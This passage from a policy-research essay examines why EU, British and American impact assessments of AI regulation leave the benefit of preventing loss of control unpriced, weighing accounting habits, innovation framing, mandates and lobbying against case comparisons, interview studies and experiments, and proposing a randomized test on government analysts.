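More than one explanation can be true. Framing and lobbying are especially hard to separate, because a company that persuades a minister that regulation stifles innovation has both lobbied successfully and spread the framing. Abiri finds American officials and AI firms making the same argument, that strict rules are too risky for a country racing China. Senator Ted Cruz made it in 2025 when he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". His announcement doesn't show whether politicians got the argument from companies or companies got it from politicians.

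### Six cases compared

| Case | What happened | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment, 2021 | Officials put no money value on any safety benefit | Accounting | Framing |
| British assessment, 2023 | Officials described loss of control but did not value it | Accounting, framing | Mandate, ignorance |
| British taskforce, 2023 | Ministers paid for a body to test frontier models | Growing knowledge | Framing |
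| EU systemic-risk duties, 2023 | Negotiators agreed on them despite industry opposition | Growing knowledge | Lobbying |
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | Officials priced the paperwork but not the benefit | Accounting | Framing, mandate |
| EU omnibus, 2025 | Officials estimated savings but not lost protection | Framing, lobbying | Accounting alone |

The European assessment of 2021 is the best evidence for the accounting explanation. Like British officials, European officials left reduced harm out of their total, even for injuries from industrial robots. They mostly avoided the tradeoff framing, so this omission can evidently occur without it.

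That comparison does not prove that the framing has no effect, because Europe's total for safety benefits was already zero and an emphasis on innovation could not have made Britain's lower. Some of that framing was also present in the European case, where the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked officials to assess the risk that companies would develop some high-risk applications outside Europe.

The 2024 American proposal has the same gap, even though the government behind it had set up an AI safety institute and wanted reports on models that might evade human control. Neither a narrow mandate nor a preference for innovation explains the gap very well.

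A narrow mandate explains part of the European case, because the Commission judged systems by their intended use. It explains little in Britain, where officials could and did discuss loss of control. When European legislators later added the systemic-risk duties, the mandate was no longer an obstacle, but still nobody estimated the monetary value of the duties' benefit. Mandates therefore seem to affect whether a law covers a risk more than whether anyone estimates the risk in money.

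Ignorance is also only a partial explanation. Officials have discussed loss of control more as AI has improved, and they now test for it, but no official total included it in 2021 and none appears to include it in 2026. Lack of data could still explain why British officials tried to put a figure on discrimination but not on catastrophe.

Britain's spending suggests that the framing doesn't simply make a government overlook loss of control. Kraus notes that in early 2023 the government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. The government published its "pro-innovation" white paper the same year, and the £100 million would have paid for the white paper's central monitoring team for about 17 years.

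Someone who blames the framing could reply that the framing discourages rules rather than research, since testing a model costs most businesses nothing. This fits Britain well, where ministers paid for tests while putting off binding rules. But the evidence was supposed to support a broader claim, that the framing leads agencies to focus on harms that are easy to count.

The 2025 omnibus fits the framing explanation best. The Commission presented its wider digital package as a way to "save billions for businesses and boost innovation". According to the Jacques Delors Centre, officials estimated savings of €5 billion for businesses and €1 billion for public administrations by 2029. Under the Commission's own guidance, they were also supposed to consider lost benefits, but they didn't, so the method alone can't explain the omission.

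Even so, the omnibus can't show that the framing was responsible. Officials who had to meet the Commission's target for cutting burdens would have counted savings even if nobody had mentioned innovation, and many companies had asked for the delay.

### How far lobbying explains the gap

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads to policy that puts private interests ahead of public ones. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly American and came from government, research and civil society. In 15 interviews they named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. In 13 they named direct advocacy, such as private meetings.

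Two of the interviewees, from an American advocacy group and an EU think tank, said that companies present safety and innovation as opposites. An AI ethics researcher said that companies also choose the measures of harm. For example, the researcher said, companies treat the diversity of people in generated text and images as the main test of ethics, even though it captures very little of the damage. This is close to the idea that industry decides what governments count, but it is one person's account and concerns a near-term harm.

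Most interviewees did not think American policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the interviews do not include the companies' own view of their motives.

Lobbying might work through legal mandates. In the same interviews, three experts said that companies push governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. A law written that way would tend to miss loss of control, as the EU's first draft did. The interviews don't show that lobbying produced that draft, though.

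The later negotiations over the AI Act are a better test because companies and some governments openly opposed rules on general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission figures held in 2023 were with industry. France had proposed extending the law to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in calling for voluntary self-regulation. By then the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Kraus reports that its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the law "could kill Mistral".

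Negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk duties despite lobbying. The lobbying may have weakened those duties, but it did not keep loss of control out of the law or persuade the Commission to change the threshold for the duties in the omnibus.

Studies of news coverage show how common the framing is, but not what effect it has. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 articles on AI regulation and identified 249 instances of what they consider capture. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

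Those shares depend on how researchers chose and read the articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they were about capture. The innovation argument appeared in 13% of the other 75, which all came from Reuters. Two readers labelled each article separately. Their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 articles and not at all for 35, so they resolved their disagreements by discussion. The categories also include governments that adopt industry's framing, but a minister who reached the same view independently might look just as captured in a news report. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure causes.

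Companies could also affect what officials count by supplying most of the evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers conclude that public comments alone give little sign of industry controlling regulators' information.

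This is useful evidence against one kind of lobbying, but it covers only what commenters cited in public. A company can report its compliance costs to an agency without citing anything, or make its case in a private meeting. Agencies also don't weigh every citation equally. Tran and colleagues describe mixed findings on whether businesses have more influence than others. In one study they describe, which covered 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

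Lobbying explains what happens to rules better than it explains the gaps in governments' totals. American agencies left similar gaps in their totals for rules on school lunches and prison rape, where AI companies had nothing at stake. In California, opposition from technology companies may have contributed to the veto of SB 1047, but it can't explain the gap in the bill's fiscal analyses, which covered only the state's own spending.

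### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real policy. The clearest support for the accounting explanation comes from *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024). In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, the researchers found that people favor whichever option does better on the quality expressed as a number.

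In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company and the other was more likely to stay. Participants saw each likelihood either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "almost certain", with a key giving the percentage for each phrase.

| Likelihoods given as numbers | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
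|---|---|
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Advancing only | 44.2% |
| Staying only | 21.8% |

Everyone had the same information, and no one was told which quality mattered more. Yet expressing only one of the qualities as a number changed the result by as much as 22 percentage points. Many impact assessments do something similar, giving costs in pounds or euros but describing safety in words.

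Chang and colleagues also asked people to choose between two proposals for a new park, one better for the community and the other more efficient. When only the community benefit was given as a number, 84.1% chose the first proposal, compared with 75.0% when only efficiency was. The effect disappeared when the numbers were awkward, such as 51/68 instead of 75/100, which suggests that people rely on figures partly because they are easy to compare. In another experiment, the effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers. This could mean that government economists are especially susceptible, though most participants were members of the public making a quick choice. Officials may also have a good reason to discount the word "high" in an assessment, since it isn't defined.

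Officials respond weakly to differences in a program's impact even when they have the numbers. In the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 American federal employees stated the most they would pay for hypothetical government programs. When a program's impact doubled, they valued it only 33% more. If each further doubling added another third, a program with a thousand times the impact would seem only about 17 times as valuable. The study didn't test differences that large, but the pattern suggests that officials could undervalue protection from a very large disaster however ministers frame regulation.

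*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) describes two presentation aids that made officials' valuations of programs more sensitive to impact. One put two programs side by side, and the other converted each program's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. With these aids, a 1% rise in impact raised the officials' valuations by about 0.53% instead of 0.33%.

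Researchers have tested the wording of AI policy on legislators, though not on regulators. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment that emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others emphasised ethics. Offices were equally likely to follow the links or sign up for a webinar whichever emphasis they received. The type of content mattered more. Compared with a description of the sending organisation, a story raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. This is modest evidence against a strong framing effect, because the experiment measured engagement rather than decisions about how much a risk matters, and its emails emphasised ethics rather than loss of control.

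In other fields, wording can affect officials' support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories meant to promote early childcare policies could reduce state legislators' support for them.

Citizens may favor safety over innovation when they have to choose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to prefer a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, who probably resemble senior officials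 more closely, favored safety less strongly.

That survey can't show the tradeoff framing's effect, because every participant saw safety and innovation as alternatives. Lundgren and Tallberg would have needed a comparison group who saw them as compatible. No experiment appears to have tested whether regulators value AI risks differently under different framings.

### A test that could separate the explanations

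Suppose researchers recruited government analysts and gave each one a file on a fictional rule that would require AI developers to test their models. Every file would describe the same rule, the same compliance costs and the same two harms, biased loan decisions and loss of control. The researchers would randomly vary the rest:

- The minister's foreword presents safety and innovation as opposed, presents them as compatible, or mentions neither.
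- The costs and the reductions in harm come as numbers or as words with a key, in the four combinations that Chang and colleagues used.
- The instructions cover harm to consumers only, or harm to anyone.
- Half of the files include laboratory evidence on loss of control.
- Half include a letter from an industry association.

The analysts would then list the harms they would assess, say which ones they would try to value, and recommend for or against the rule. If changing only the foreword changed their lists, that would be good evidence for a framing effect. If the foreword made no difference but they recommended the rule more often when the harms had numbers, that would support the accounting explanation. The researchers should also check whether the foreword reduces attention to loss of control more than to biased loans, because a framing that reduced attention to both equally would not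 shift attention towards near-term harms.

The researchers would need a fairly large sample. If 40% of analysts tried to value loss of control after a neutral foreword and 30% after a tradeoff one, they would need about 700 people across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use the same people to test the other features. To learn whether the foreword matters more when the harms have no numbers, they would need about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

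Recruiting 700 officials is feasible. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort et al. tested how 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, value and learn from research. Analysts who write impact assessments are a smaller group, so researchers would probably have to recruit them in several countries.

An analyst who works for a minister for years is under different pressure from one who spends an hour reading that minister's foreword. Lobbying may also have most of its effect earlier, when ministers decide which rules to draft. A government could run a more realistic trial by randomly choosing which real proposals must include a break-even figure for catastrophic risk, then comparing the options ministers choose with and without the figure. Since few departments write more than a handful of AI rules, the trial would have to include proposals on other rare disasters, such as pandemics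 and dam failures.
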